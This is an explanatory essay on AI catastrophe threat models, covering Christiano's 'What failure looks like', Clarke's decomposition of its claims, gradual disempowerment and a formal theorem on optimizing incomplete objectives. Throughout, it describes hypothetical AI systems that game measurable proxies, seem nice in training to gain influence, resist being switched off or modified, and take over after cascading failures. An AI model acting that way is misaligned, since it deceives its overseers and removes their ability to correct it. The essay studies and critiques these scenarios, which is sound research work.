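# Turning AI Failure Stories into Formal Models and Threat-Model Taxonomies

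## The stories and what it means to make them precise

People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have often made their case by telling stories. These stories usually start with technology like today's, describe companies and governments handing more and more work to AI systems, and end with people having lost control of their future. Since about 2020, other researchers have tried to turn these stories into more precise forms, such as lists of claims, theorems, probability estimates and classification schemes.

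The best-known story is *What failure looks like*, which AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted on 17 March 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. When the forum's users later voted on 116 posts from that year, it came first among the 61 voters with the most standing on the site (*2019 Review*).

Christiano wanted to describe what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. A year earlier, in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he had defined an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. (He gave "intent alignment" as the more specific name for this property in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021).) The definition concerns the system's motives, not its competence, so a system that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them counts as aligned even if the operator prefers oranges.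 The story depends on this definition, which Christiano had called "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. He thought "what the operator wants" was even harder to pin down.

He thought failure would probably grow out of AI systems already in broad use across the economy. He contrasted this with what he called the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a single powerful and malicious system takes its creators by surprise and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. If progress were fast enough, he wrote, he would expect something closer to this caricature, with the same basic problems playing out inside one laboratory.

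### Part I: easily measured goals

Christiano points out that it is easier to persuade Bob to vote for Alice than to help him figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. A persuader can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase one's wealth on paper than one's effective control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, because it consists largely of trying an enormous number of strategies and keeping those that score well.

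Reported crime is a proxy here, a simpler objective that people pursue in place of what they care about. The idea that proxies fail under pressure is usually called Goodhart's law, after an economist who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*. *Building less-flawed metrics* credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with seeing the problem first. The standard everyday example, which also opens *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), is the school test. Scores are a fair guide to the quality of teaching until they become the target. Then teachers drill their pupils for the test, and the scores stop reflecting the quality of the education.

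In Part I this happens to most of the proxies a society relies on. Corporations pursue profit at first by serving customers, and eventually mostly by manipulating them, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors in these companies try to use the proceeds to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them.

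For a while people cope by noticing when a proxy has gone wrong, improving it, and adding rules against the worst abuses. Crime figures in England and Wales are a real example of a proxy that people could still repair. Inspectors found that police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, and in 2014 the statistics watchdog withdrew the figures' official accreditation, as the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* recounts. Ten years later, Ed Humpherson's *Review of the quality of police recorded crime statistics* reported significant improvements in recording.

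Christiano claims that this ability runs out, a failure he calls "going out with a whimper". As society comes to depend on systems too complex for human reasoning, repairing the proxies also comes to rely on trial and error, guided by some further easily measured objective. Large attempts at reform then run into millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People do get richer for a time, educated observers disagree about whether the situation is bad, and any state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. In the end, people have no real ability to influence where their society is going.

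### Part II: systems that seek influence

The second half of *What failure looks like* is about AI systems that seek influence. Christiano uses "influence" to mean something closer to power than to persuasion, and he later gave control of the military as a central example.

Training searches through a vast number of policies (learned rules for deciding what to do) and keeps the ones that perform well. Suppose one of these policies seeks influence and understands its situation. Performing well in training is a good strategy for it, because developers give more influence to systems that perform well. Its score looks the same as that of a policy that straightforwardly does what its developers intended.

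Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such a policy. He worried that a wide variety of goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. Training modifies policies gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right aims before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. But a system with an imperfect grasp of its goal would eventually become that sophisticated, and then a little more influence-seeking would raise its score just as well as a slightly better understanding of the goal. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would emerge by default. Testing offers limited protection, because if people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence.

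For a long time the influence-seekers are useful and look innocuous. Then some automated systems fail, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Their failure makes the disturbance larger, which pushes more systems into conditions unlike their training, and those fail too. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. By this point people could no longer recover from a general breakdown, so an influence-seeker now gains more from holding influence after the breakdown than from continuing to cooperate with existing institutions. This scenario is "going out with a bang", although he also describes a version with no visible catastrophe, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

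### Detail, probability and testing

Near the end of the post, Christiano wrote, "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." A story cannot be more probable than its least probable event. If a story has eight steps, and each has a 70% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of about 6% (0.7 to the eighth power). A ninth such step lowers it to 4%. We can infer little from this about how likely catastrophe is, because many different stories can end in catastrophe. Ten mutually exclusive eight-step stories like this one would have a combined probability of about 58%.

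Christiano put his confidence in the general claim that if machine learning routinely produces influence-seekers and people cannot select against them, things will probably go badly. The disobeyed order only illustrates this claim. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he told his audience that they could cut almost every single thing he said and some risk would remain. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, went further in a comment on *What failure looks like*. Dai doubted that any one story, even a broad one, could capture most of the probability, and worried that readers would remember a vivid story as the main thing to fear.

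But leaving out details can make a story less convincing. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, came back to the post looking for examples of influence-seeking systems, found it "all very vague", and lowered his credence in the scenario. He wrote that the passage on cascading failures did not constrain his expectations about what the systems would be doing. He asked whether AI would have to control the military before a failure became irrecoverable, or whether control of basic infrastructure would be enough. He also asked how well the systems would need to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time.

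I think Ngo's reaction is reasonable because details are a kind of evidence, even though, by probability alone, a vaguer story should be more likely because it rules out less.

A writer who can fill in a story's details without contradiction has shown that at least one path to the outcome exists. Ngo had already objected that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would have reason to police each other. He noted that every world leader could in principle launch a coup on the same day, but that this does not make it likely. Dai replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. The post does not contain enough detail to settle the matter.

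Missing detail also makes a story hard to test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about a different text, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a theory of deep learning is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems.

Christiano's story is partly open to the same charge. He expects small failures along the way, but adds that if people are good at stopping those, there may be no medium-sized warnings. A quiet decade would therefore be only weak evidence against his story. Part I has the opposite problem because it fits the present too well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in the comments whether it described a future catastrophe or just current events. In the later talk, however, Christiano made a loose prediction that if the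 problems he described there were real, clear experimental evidence would probably arrive in advance.

### Development models and risk models

Rohin Shah, who had recently joined the AI company DeepMind, proposed a way to see what a story lacks. *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, the announcement for his talk on 14 February 2021, describes a threat model as roughly a story of how the world gets from today to an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. With a good threat model, one can judge a piece of research by how much less likely it makes the story.

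In the slides for his talk *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah splits a threat model into two parts. A development model describes how people come to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, by which he means a powerful AI system). A risk model describes how that system then leads to catastrophe. Both parts have to be about the same kind of system, and Shah thought the familiar threat models didn't meet this requirement.

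One of them features a utility maximizer, an agent that always picks the action with the best expected score on some fixed function. It has a clear risk model, because power, survival and resources help with almost any goal. But nobody had explained how engineers would come to build such an agent, so nobody could estimate how likely it was. Stories about large language models, or about neural networks trained by reward, had the opposite problem. They described a plausible route to AGI but not how AGI would then lead to disaster. Shah offered his own candidate, in which networks trained on diverse tasks develop general skills, something in the world changes (a pandemic, say), and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. Even so, he wrote on his closing slide that compelling examples of these models did not yet exist.

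Under Shah's two-part definition, Part II of Christiano's post has a fairly full risk model but a deliberately thin development model. Christiano wrote that the concern "doesn't rest on a detailed story about modern ML training", and that it would hold even for an economy of interacting agents with no single network at its centre. Leaving out that detail makes the argument more general. The AI Alignment Forum's *Threat Models (AI)* page has since adopted Shah's definition and lists Christiano's post as an example.

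By 2026 Shah was head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, and he told 80,000 Hours that he still knew of no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. He finds it plausible enough to work on, but thinks the existing arguments show only that it could happen and have significant holes as arguments that it is likely.

### Three kinds of translation

The simplest way to make a story precise is to rewrite it as a list of claims, so that a reader can accept some and reject others. One later post reduces Part I to five claims. Other authors assign a probability to each premise and multiply the probabilities. A list stays close to the original text, but it also keeps the original's terms, so a claim about "human reasoning" or "control" may be no clearer once it has a probability.

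To turn a story into a formal model, researchers replace its vocabulary with defined variables, state their assumptions and prove what follows. One such theorem concerns what happens to everything people value when a machine optimizes an objective that omits some of it. The conclusion is certain if the assumptions hold. But the model leaves out anything not represented by a symbol, which in Part I could include the investors, police and voters who try to put things right.

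A taxonomy sorts many stories by features such as the technical cause or the path to harm. One example is *Threat Model Literature Review*, which a DeepMind team published in November 2022. The team weighed the strengths and weaknesses of each threat model to help choose research projects, and warned against reading the results as an all-things-considered judgement. Sorting stories this way makes it easy to see which ones share a mechanism, but it isn't evidence for any of them.

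It is worth asking of any such translation which part of the story it confirmed, which part it left out, and which part turned out never to have been specified. A proof can confirm only that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, and it takes other evidence to show that the world meets them. An omission is harmless if the mechanism works without the missing piece, but it may remove a step the argument needs. For example, a model of Part I in which nobody tries to repair the proxies cannot show that repair fails.

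The unspecified parts of a story are the hardest to notice because readers fill them in without realizing it. A Vox article read Part I as ending in human irrelevance without a violent takeover. Carl Shulman commented on *What failure looks like* that Christiano's phrasing misled people into thinking that no robot armies seize control in his scenarios. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important aspect of Part II. He did not expect them to be a short-term concern in Part I, but he thought a robot takeover would follow soon after, perhaps within about a year. He conceded "a miscommunication about the end state". The slow decline that takes up half of the post might therefore seem short to an onlooker.

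## The story of Part I broken into claims

Christiano made many of his clarifications in the comments beneath his story, which were long and hard to cite. In July 2020 Ben Pace, one of the people who run LessWrong, condensed the post and its comments into a summary. He said in a comment on *What failure looks like* that he had cut the post to half its length and the discussion to less than a tenth.

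Pace spelled out some limits that are easy to miss in the original. Christiano assumes a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Several AI systems may hold power at the end, whether they cooperate or fight. The story covers only failures of intent alignment, so it leaves out, for example, a war in which nations destroy each other with AI weapons that work as intended.

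Pace warned that he had probably made most of his mistakes where he tried to be more concrete than the original. One likely example is his version of Part I, in which every official figure looks excellent while crime continues and people's lives are miserable. That leaves little to disagree about once somebody finds out the facts, whereas Christiano's version leaves room for honest disagreement because people do get richer for a while.

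Readers also objected to Pace's labels, which were "failure by loss of control" for Part I and "failure by enemy action" for Part II. One commenter replied that "enemy" suggests hostile people deploying AI, or an AI that hates its makers, whereas Christiano was worried about systems that people accidentally misalign and that then pursue power and resources. The commenter preferred Christiano's own term, "influence-seeking". Pace answered that agency was a core part of the story. In it, people build agents that work for them, and at some point the agents turn on them, so he saw little difference here between an accident and an adversary.

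The adversaries all appear in Part II, but Part I does not say that its own systems are narrow (built for one kind of task) or non-agentic (not planning towards goals). Richard Ngo read it that way, and Christiano corrected him in the comments on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. Ngo had taken the phrase about reasoning "honed by trial-and-error" to describe machines that know too little about the world to find solutions any other way. Christiano meant that people do the trial and error. A system may understand very well what it is doing, but its developers do not, so they can only choose between systems by looking at results. A system that understands its situation may also be able to resist correction, which matters for the rest of the story.

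### Clarke's five claims

Sam Clarke, who later classified takeover scenarios with Sammy Martin, spent much of a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford on Part I, which he found "more confusing and nebulous" than Part II. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) he reduced it to five claims:

1. In the world today, it is easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure than goals that are hard to measure.
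2. Machine learning is especially good at pursuing easily measured goals, as long as nobody has found a satisfactory technical solution to intent alignment.
3. People will try to harness this by designing easily measured proxies for what they care about, and will deploy AI systems across society to optimize them.
4. People will give these systems more and more influence, until the systems that run law enforcement, for instance, may be making all the decisions.
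5. Eventually the proxies will come apart from what people care about, but by then people will be unable to take back influence, and will have permanently lost some of their ability to steer the future.

Someone who doubts the story can accept claim 1, since it describes schools and police forces as they are now. Disagreement starts at claim 2. Commenting on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann pointed out that human organisations also chase what is easy to measure, and asked why powerful AI should make this worse. He reasoned that a generally intelligent system ought to be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano granted that AI need not be biased towards measurable goals, but he was describing machine learning as it exists, which depends on trial and error.

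Ngo raised a narrower objection. Training uses so much feedback that each piece must take very little time and effort to collect, but developers can use slower, more thorough checks when they decide whether to keep a system in use. Suppose they train a police AI on daily complaint figures and then audit it thoroughly after a year. The system would never have learned to game the audit. Christiano replied that developers would find ways to train on the thorough checks too. He also thought the two kinds of feedback were much closer to each other than to what people want, since both measure how things look to people. He called it a wide-open empirical question how such systems would generalize, so claim 2 remains a conjecture about training.

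Claim 5 combines two claims, that proxies diverge from what people want and that people lose the ability to replace them. The first can be true without the second, as happened with crime recording in England and Wales. Clarke concentrated on the second because he thought Christiano had not explained it. As Clarke read Part I, AI systems do not directly cause human extinction, so it is an existential catastrophe in itself only if it ends in lock-in, with people stuck in a worse world than they could have had. He found that the post did not explain why lock-in is likely or how bad the resulting world would be.

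*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states more precisely what such a story must establish. Survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. The paper rates people's influence from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence) and uses a separate number that falls as permanent loss becomes more likely. An occupied country with powerful allies might have very little influence over its own affairs but a good chance of regaining it. Christiano described the loss of influence in some detail but said much less about why nobody could restore it.

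### Five ways to get stuck

Clarke proposed five mechanisms. Short-term incentives, regulatory capture and ambiguity explain why people might keep handing over influence after some of them see that it will end badly. Dependency and opposition are meant to explain why the delay in stopping becomes permanent.

Short-term incentives arise because most companies and governments have objectives such as profit or re-election. Those that refuse to use AI will tend to miss these objectives and lose influence to those that use it, even if both can see that the proxies will eventually fail. Clarke gives the example of predictive policing in the United States. He writes that police departments keep using algorithms that are biased against people of colour because the software is cheap and helps them meet their crime targets. A chief who stopped using it might see reported crime rise and suffer professionally.

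Shah doubted that this was a good example. He wasn't sure that people thinking carefully about the long term would choose more crime, higher costs and human bias over less crime, lower costs and algorithmic bias. Clarke agreed that an algorithm with a crude goal can sometimes be better than people with the wrong goal. He added that choosing the algorithm might still entrench it or set a precedent, and that this would matter more once such systems were more capable.

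Regulatory capture is a more familiar problem, in which people who profit from the systems will oppose attempts to restrain them. Clarke cites Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to respond to problems with user data and misinformation in the 2016 election.

It may also be unclear whether anything has gone wrong. An official who thinks things are going well can point to rising figures, because AI systems are pushing those figures up. A critic might have only a vague sense that the world isn't as good as it could be. Without agreement that a problem exists, it is harder to persuade competitors to hold back together.

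To explain dependency, Clarke asks what people would do if new research suggested that using electricity would make the long-term future worse. He expects they would look for ways to modify the grid and for flaws in the research, but would not give up electricity. Giving it up would at least destabilise society and make conflict more likely. People would also lose skills by relying on AI. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, there would be little reason to pay for the medical and law schools that could train human replacements.

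Finally, the AI systems may oppose attempts to take back influence. The mild form continues the ambiguity, because systems that optimize reported satisfaction get better at managing what people see and want. In the stronger form, a system resists being switched off or modified because its score would fall. Clarke thought the danger depended on how general the systems were. A police AI that minimizes complaints received by the end of the day would gain nothing from a long advertising campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless, though it might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could distract its opponents with other issues, or cut funding for research on AI that pursues harder-to-measure goals.

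Shah replied to Clarke that he expected lock-in because of dependency and opposition, and that the other three mechanisms were relevant but less important. This seems right, since societies have often overcome lobbying and disagreement, though late. Christiano later combined the same two mechanisms on AXRP, comparing the AI systems to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated the world's work. People would have no other options, and the employees could clearly stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

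### Three precedents

Clarke then looked for cases where these mechanisms had already operated. Climate change illustrates the mechanisms that cause delay. Companies that stop burning fossil fuels lose out to those that continue, five oil companies have spent €251 million lobbying the EU since 2010, and scientists did not reach a consensus until the 1990s that human emissions were contributing to warming. But the damage is irreversible because of the physics of the climate, so the case shows people acting too late rather than losing the power to act.

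The agricultural revolution is a better example of dependency. Clarke accepts the view, which he notes is disputed, that farming made life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, harder physical work and a poorer diet. Farming communities still grew larger than their neighbours and displaced them. After some generations they could hardly have returned to foraging, because they had too many people to feed and had probably lost the skills.

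Clarke considers the colonisation of New Zealand a fairly close precedent for Part I. In 1769 the Māori were the only people living there. The British bought land from them with goods such as guns and metal tools. This was a good trade for any single tribe, and refusing it was dangerous because the Musket Wars devastated tribes without guns, but it was ruinous for the Māori as a whole. By Clarke's figures, the British bought more than 30% of the country in 1848 for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. The land allowed more settlers to arrive and dominate an economy based on farming.

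For some time, an observer could reasonably have thought that things were going well. Most early contact was peaceful, trade made the Māori better off in absolute terms, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British had established themselves, cooperation was no longer their best way to get what they wanted. They broke agreements about land use, confiscated more land under the New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863, and fought the New Zealand Wars. By 1872 they had substantial influence over the country's future, and Clarke writes that Māori values have since been just one of many influences on it.

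Shah called this "a surprisingly good fit". It shows how a series of individually sensible trades can add up to a permanent loss of control. But it fits Part I less well on the most important point, because the Māori had not given the British a proxy to optimize. The British arrived with their own aims, and their willingness to fight for those aims made the loss permanent, so they look more like the influence-seekers of Part II. None of the three precedents combines dependency with opposition, the two mechanisms Shah and Christiano emphasize most. Clarke finds dependency only in farming and opposition only in New Zealand.

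Clarke thought AI would probably make matters worse than in the precedents. Earlier technological revolutions still needed people at most stages of production, whereas Part I assumes that AI is responsible for a very large fraction of the economy. Misinformation could split people's attention enough to prevent collective action, even if it convinced nobody of anything false. He was less sure whether faster change would be worse. It leaves less time to respond, but slow change is easy to ignore, and he suspected that governments would have done more about climate change if its effects had come sooner.

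He called all this "cautious but far from decisive evidence" that lock-in is plausible. A bigger limitation is that he picked precedents in which the mechanisms had played out, and left it to future work to look for cases in which they hadn't. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* describes a small case of this kind. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way of solving a large class of optimization problems, and later used it to plan his diet on an IBM computer. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

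Dantzig immediately saw that the answer was absurd, and he was free to ignore it. Christiano expects people to correct their proxies in much the same way for a while, so the anecdote doesn't contradict his view. But it suggests that a bad objective is fairly harmless as long as people can recognise and reject the result, so most of the argument depends on claim 5.

### How bad the result would be

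Clarke described four possible versions of the locked-in world. In the worst, people become so much less powerful than AI systems that they slowly go extinct, as insects do in our world. In another, AI has cured disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities. The other two are better than the present. In one, people keep some influence as one force among many and can use perhaps 1% of the resources they could have reached in the universe. In the other, they correct the proxies often enough to capture much of what they value and lead fairly worthwhile lives, but they still don't use everything available to them.

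He thought Christiano had something like the 1% world in mind, but he couldn't see why that outcome was the most likely. Carl Shulman had already argued in a comment on *What failure looks like* that intermediate outcomes like this are unstable. In his view, people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to fix problems such as feeds that maximize clicks, while people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose almost all control. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's post, expected that most goals that are easy to measure would lead to a world without people if systems optimized them hard enough, because very few arrangements of matter include humans and an optimizer has no reason to preserve them. Two people who assign the same probability to Part I could therefore be predicting very different things.

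One way to estimate severity is to look at institutions that already optimize proxies. Clarke's main example is CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime and police activity, which also influences officers' pay and promotion. According to Clarke, who relied on a podcast, it made cities much safer at first, but officers later under-reported crimes and targeted people of the same race and age as the people committing them. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. If the officers were right, the actual crime rate was about three times the reported one.

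Clarke thinks it plausible that this pressure left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat, since police introduced other successful measures at the same time. The figures can't establish that, and a 40% fall in crime is still a large improvement. They are better evidence for the first half of claim 5, that a proxy can diverge widely from its target while the institution using it reports a success. Clarke's milder example is the pressure on academics to publish, which does some damage to research but has no obviously better replacement.

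People eventually caught the tampering with CompStat. Clarke attributed this to human institutions being at least somewhat interpretable, and worried that it would be harder to catch machine learning systems interfering with the measurements. Shah replied that these systems are much more interpretable than humans, so replacing people with them shouldn't make much difference, although replacing an entire institution with a single system might. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that a newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, while it is hard to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post.

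Clarke conceded he had been imagining AI systems that replace whole institutions, and that Part I seemed closer to AI systems replacing individual people. But he wasn't sure the second arrangement would last. He thought institutions of AI systems might work best with a structure very different from a human one, and competition could push them towards it even if nobody outside could follow what they were doing. Shah expected AI systems to stay modular at roughly human levels of ability, though he admitted this was not a strong argument. He also thought that by the time AI had replaced whole institutions, it would probably be far too late to do anything. It isn't clear from Christiano's post which stage the story describes, so it is hard to tell how long people could go on catching failures.

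### Whether lock-in requires power-seeking

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, later wrote an overview of threat models that listed Part I separately from power-seeking AI, under Christiano's heading "You get what you measure". Nanda noted that a recent survey had narrowly rated the Part I scenario the most plausible threat model. He thought AI would plausibly make the excessive focus on metrics significantly worse, but found it highly unclear whether this would lead to an existential catastrophe. He referred readers to Clarke for examples of lock-in.

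A commenter replied that Part I belonged under power-seeking AI. The commenter went through Clarke's five mechanisms and asked whether any could turn misaligned AI into an existential catastrophe if the AI did not seek power.

Short-term incentives and ambiguity make problems harder to fix today, but the commenter saw no reason why they would be much worse in hundreds of years, and even a long delay would not amount to lock-in. Regulatory capture is a worry about companies with bad values, which making AI do what its operators want would not fix. Dependency explains why people would keep using AI, but not why they would keep using misaligned AI. The commenter's example was YouTube, whose recommendation algorithm at first maximized clicks. YouTube later modified it to learn from human feedback without having to stop recommending videos. The remaining reason, opposition, is itself a form of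 power-seeking.

Christiano largely agreed. "I think misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in," he wrote in a reply that a user called Mau later copied beneath *What failure looks like*. He considered the catastrophic versions of Part I a subset or a framing of misaligned power-seeking. He thought the preference for measurable goals might also, to a lesser extent, make AI less useful for problems with slow feedback, such as improving governance. But he saw this as a missed opportunity, in the same category as the failures of the education system.

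This concession removes most of the case for treating Part I as a separate threat model. Claims 1 to 4 could all be true, and the proxies could come apart from what people want, and the result might still be a badly run society that could recover. Part I does keep its own account of where a dangerous goal comes from. A system in Part I might resist correction because it cares about the complaint figures its developers chose, whereas an influence-seeker in Part II only pretends to care about them. Even that difference is one of degree. Christiano told Ngo that a system trying to optimize its own evaluations "continuously fades into" the second scenario, because controlling the evaluation eventually means controlling everything that could affect it. (DeepMind's safety team later classified the technical cause and the path to catastrophe separately, which allows the two parts to differ in one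 and share the other.)

A defender of the slow decline could question the commenter's assumption that people have hundreds of years. Ngo had asked under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* why people couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the systems with better ones. Christiano replied that there might not be time. He found it quite plausible that massive investment in the problem would begin only five to ten years before growth accelerated beyond anything people could follow. Afterwards, everything might look "dandy" to people who could no longer perceive or affect most of the world. He admitted that he should have included this period in the post. If he is right about growth, a ten-year delay could make the loss permanent. But something would still have to keep people from discovering what was happening and acting on it during those years, and it's not obvious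 what would do that other than AI systems that had a reason to.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the defender a stronger answer. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If AI systems took over the work, wages would shrink and so would people's power as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence the rules, and companies that kept people involved would lose to those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues think the outcome could be effectively irreversible, even if AI systems never made a coordinated attempt to seek power.

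Their argument uses incentives, capture and dependency from Clarke's list and adds a loss of bargaining power. It also replies to the YouTube example. YouTube had reasons to listen to complaints as long as its viewers and advertisers were people with money to spend, but an automated company that sold mainly to other automated companies might have no such reason.

However, Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this decline, whereas Christiano had set out to describe what happens when intent alignment fails. With this answer, the defender can therefore keep a slow catastrophe without power-seeking AI, but has to give up the claim that misaligned AI causes it. Clarke had already suggested in a footnote that Part I might happen even after a satisfactory solution to intent alignment, but left the matter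 for another time.

Others have since tried to fill in the steps. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, which could win on efficiency even if their work drifts from human values. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models the central feedback loop, with an AI adviser that optimizes something other than its user's power to act. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that treat human deliberation as an inefficiency and delegate more, so that people lose the capacity to contest decisions and the change becomes irreversible. Irreversibility is the difficult step, because people can relearn a lost skill if they have the time and nobody stops them.

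Critics doubt that people would let things get so far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that people could respond to the problems as they emerge, though this may be too late in a takeover. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have usually reinterpreted new technologies, organised around them and sometimes changed their course.

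Clarke's five mechanisms are likewise all reasons why attempts at correction might fail, and he doesn't list reasons why they might succeed. Without such a list, it is hard to go from showing that lock-in is possible to estimating how probable it is. Clarke suggested that a game-theoretic model might be one way to try.

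## A theorem about optimizing an incomplete objective

Economists already have formal models of delegation, so their work was an obvious place to look for a more exact version of Christiano's story. In a principal-agent problem, a principal hands work to an agent who has different interests and whom the principal cannot fully monitor. An employer who can't see whether a worker is shirking may have to pay more than the minimum the worker would accept. Economists call the excess an agency rent.

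The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear did not fit the large literature on agency failures. Hanson took Christiano's story to mean that smarter agents would extract rents so large that people would end up far worse off than before.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (February 2020), Carlier and Davidson examined whether the economic models count against the story. Christiano told them that the rents need not be unusually large. In his view, rents make AI systems collectively richer, and the trouble comes later, when people have to share influence with a wealthy new competitor or fight it. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. A principal-agent model can estimate how much an agent earns but does not cover what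 the agent later does with the money. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature was no evidence against Christiano's story and not much evidence for it.

They did think new models could estimate the rents, which matter because rents would make AI systems rich. Rents tend to be larger when a task is complex and hard to monitor, and smaller when many agents compete for the work, as AI systems might because they are easy to copy. But existing models were a poor fit. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract and that the principal knows every action open to the agent.

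Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist, told them that a model without that last assumption was easy to write down. Suppose a principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, with only carbon capture in mind. If another chemical reaction would also reduce it but indirectly kill everyone, the principal has paid the agent to kill everyone. Garrett thought economists might have given such cases little attention because the conclusion follows so directly.

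In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled a principal who can tell an agent about only some of the things the principal values. They asked when optimizing such an incomplete objective does harm, however well chosen the objective is.

The theorem resembles Part I of Christiano's story, but they did not present it as a model of that story. The paper opens with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved when his food did, and the supplement still has the earlier title *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020). The paper's 36 references include two technical papers that Christiano co-wrote but not *What failure looks like*. The economic idea behind the theorem comes from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which compares an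 AI system's objective to a contract that leaves things out, such as what happens to the payment if a crop of peas is rotten.

### The human and the robot

The model has one human and one robot, which stand for any designer and any AI system. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, each measuring an attribute the human cares about. The human's true utility, U, is a continuous function that increases with each attribute.

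The human cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. A second continuous function, C, represents limited resources, and a state is possible only if C is zero or less. C rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses more of the available resources. Every attribute also has a lower bound.

The human cannot change the world directly and has to work through the robot. Ideally the human would give the robot U, but that would require listing everything that matters, which the model assumes is impractical. Instead the human picks fewer than L attributes and gives the robot a proxy that depends only on those, leaving the rest unmentioned.

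The robot then changes the world gradually and may follow any continuous path through possible states, as long as the proxy eventually reaches its highest possible value or gets arbitrarily close to it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the robot's behaviour. Unmentioned attributes do not count in its objective, but it has no hostility to the human and no hidden goal.

In a two-attribute example, x is the output of a factory and y is the cleanliness of the river beside it. The human values them equally, so U = x + y, and the resource constraint is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. Both attributes start at zero, so a negative value means less than at the start. The starting state uses all the available resources (e⁰ + e⁰ = 2), and no other possible state has a higher true utility. The human then tells the robot to maximize x and doesn't mention the river.

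### Unmentioned attributes fall to their floors

Theorem 1 applies to any proxy that omits at least one attribute and increases with each attribute it includes. If the robot's path converges to a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

To prove the theorem, suppose the robot has stopped with cleanliness at −0.5, which is above its floor and allows an output of 0.33. Reducing cleanliness to −0.6 would free enough resources to raise output to 0.37. That would increase the proxy, so the robot had not finished optimizing it. The same reasoning applies to any state in which an unmentioned attribute is above its floor.

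How much the human loses depends on where the floor is. In the example, the final state for three different floors is as follows.

| Floor of y | Final x | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| −5 | 0.69 | −4.31 |
| −10 | 0.69 | −9.31 |

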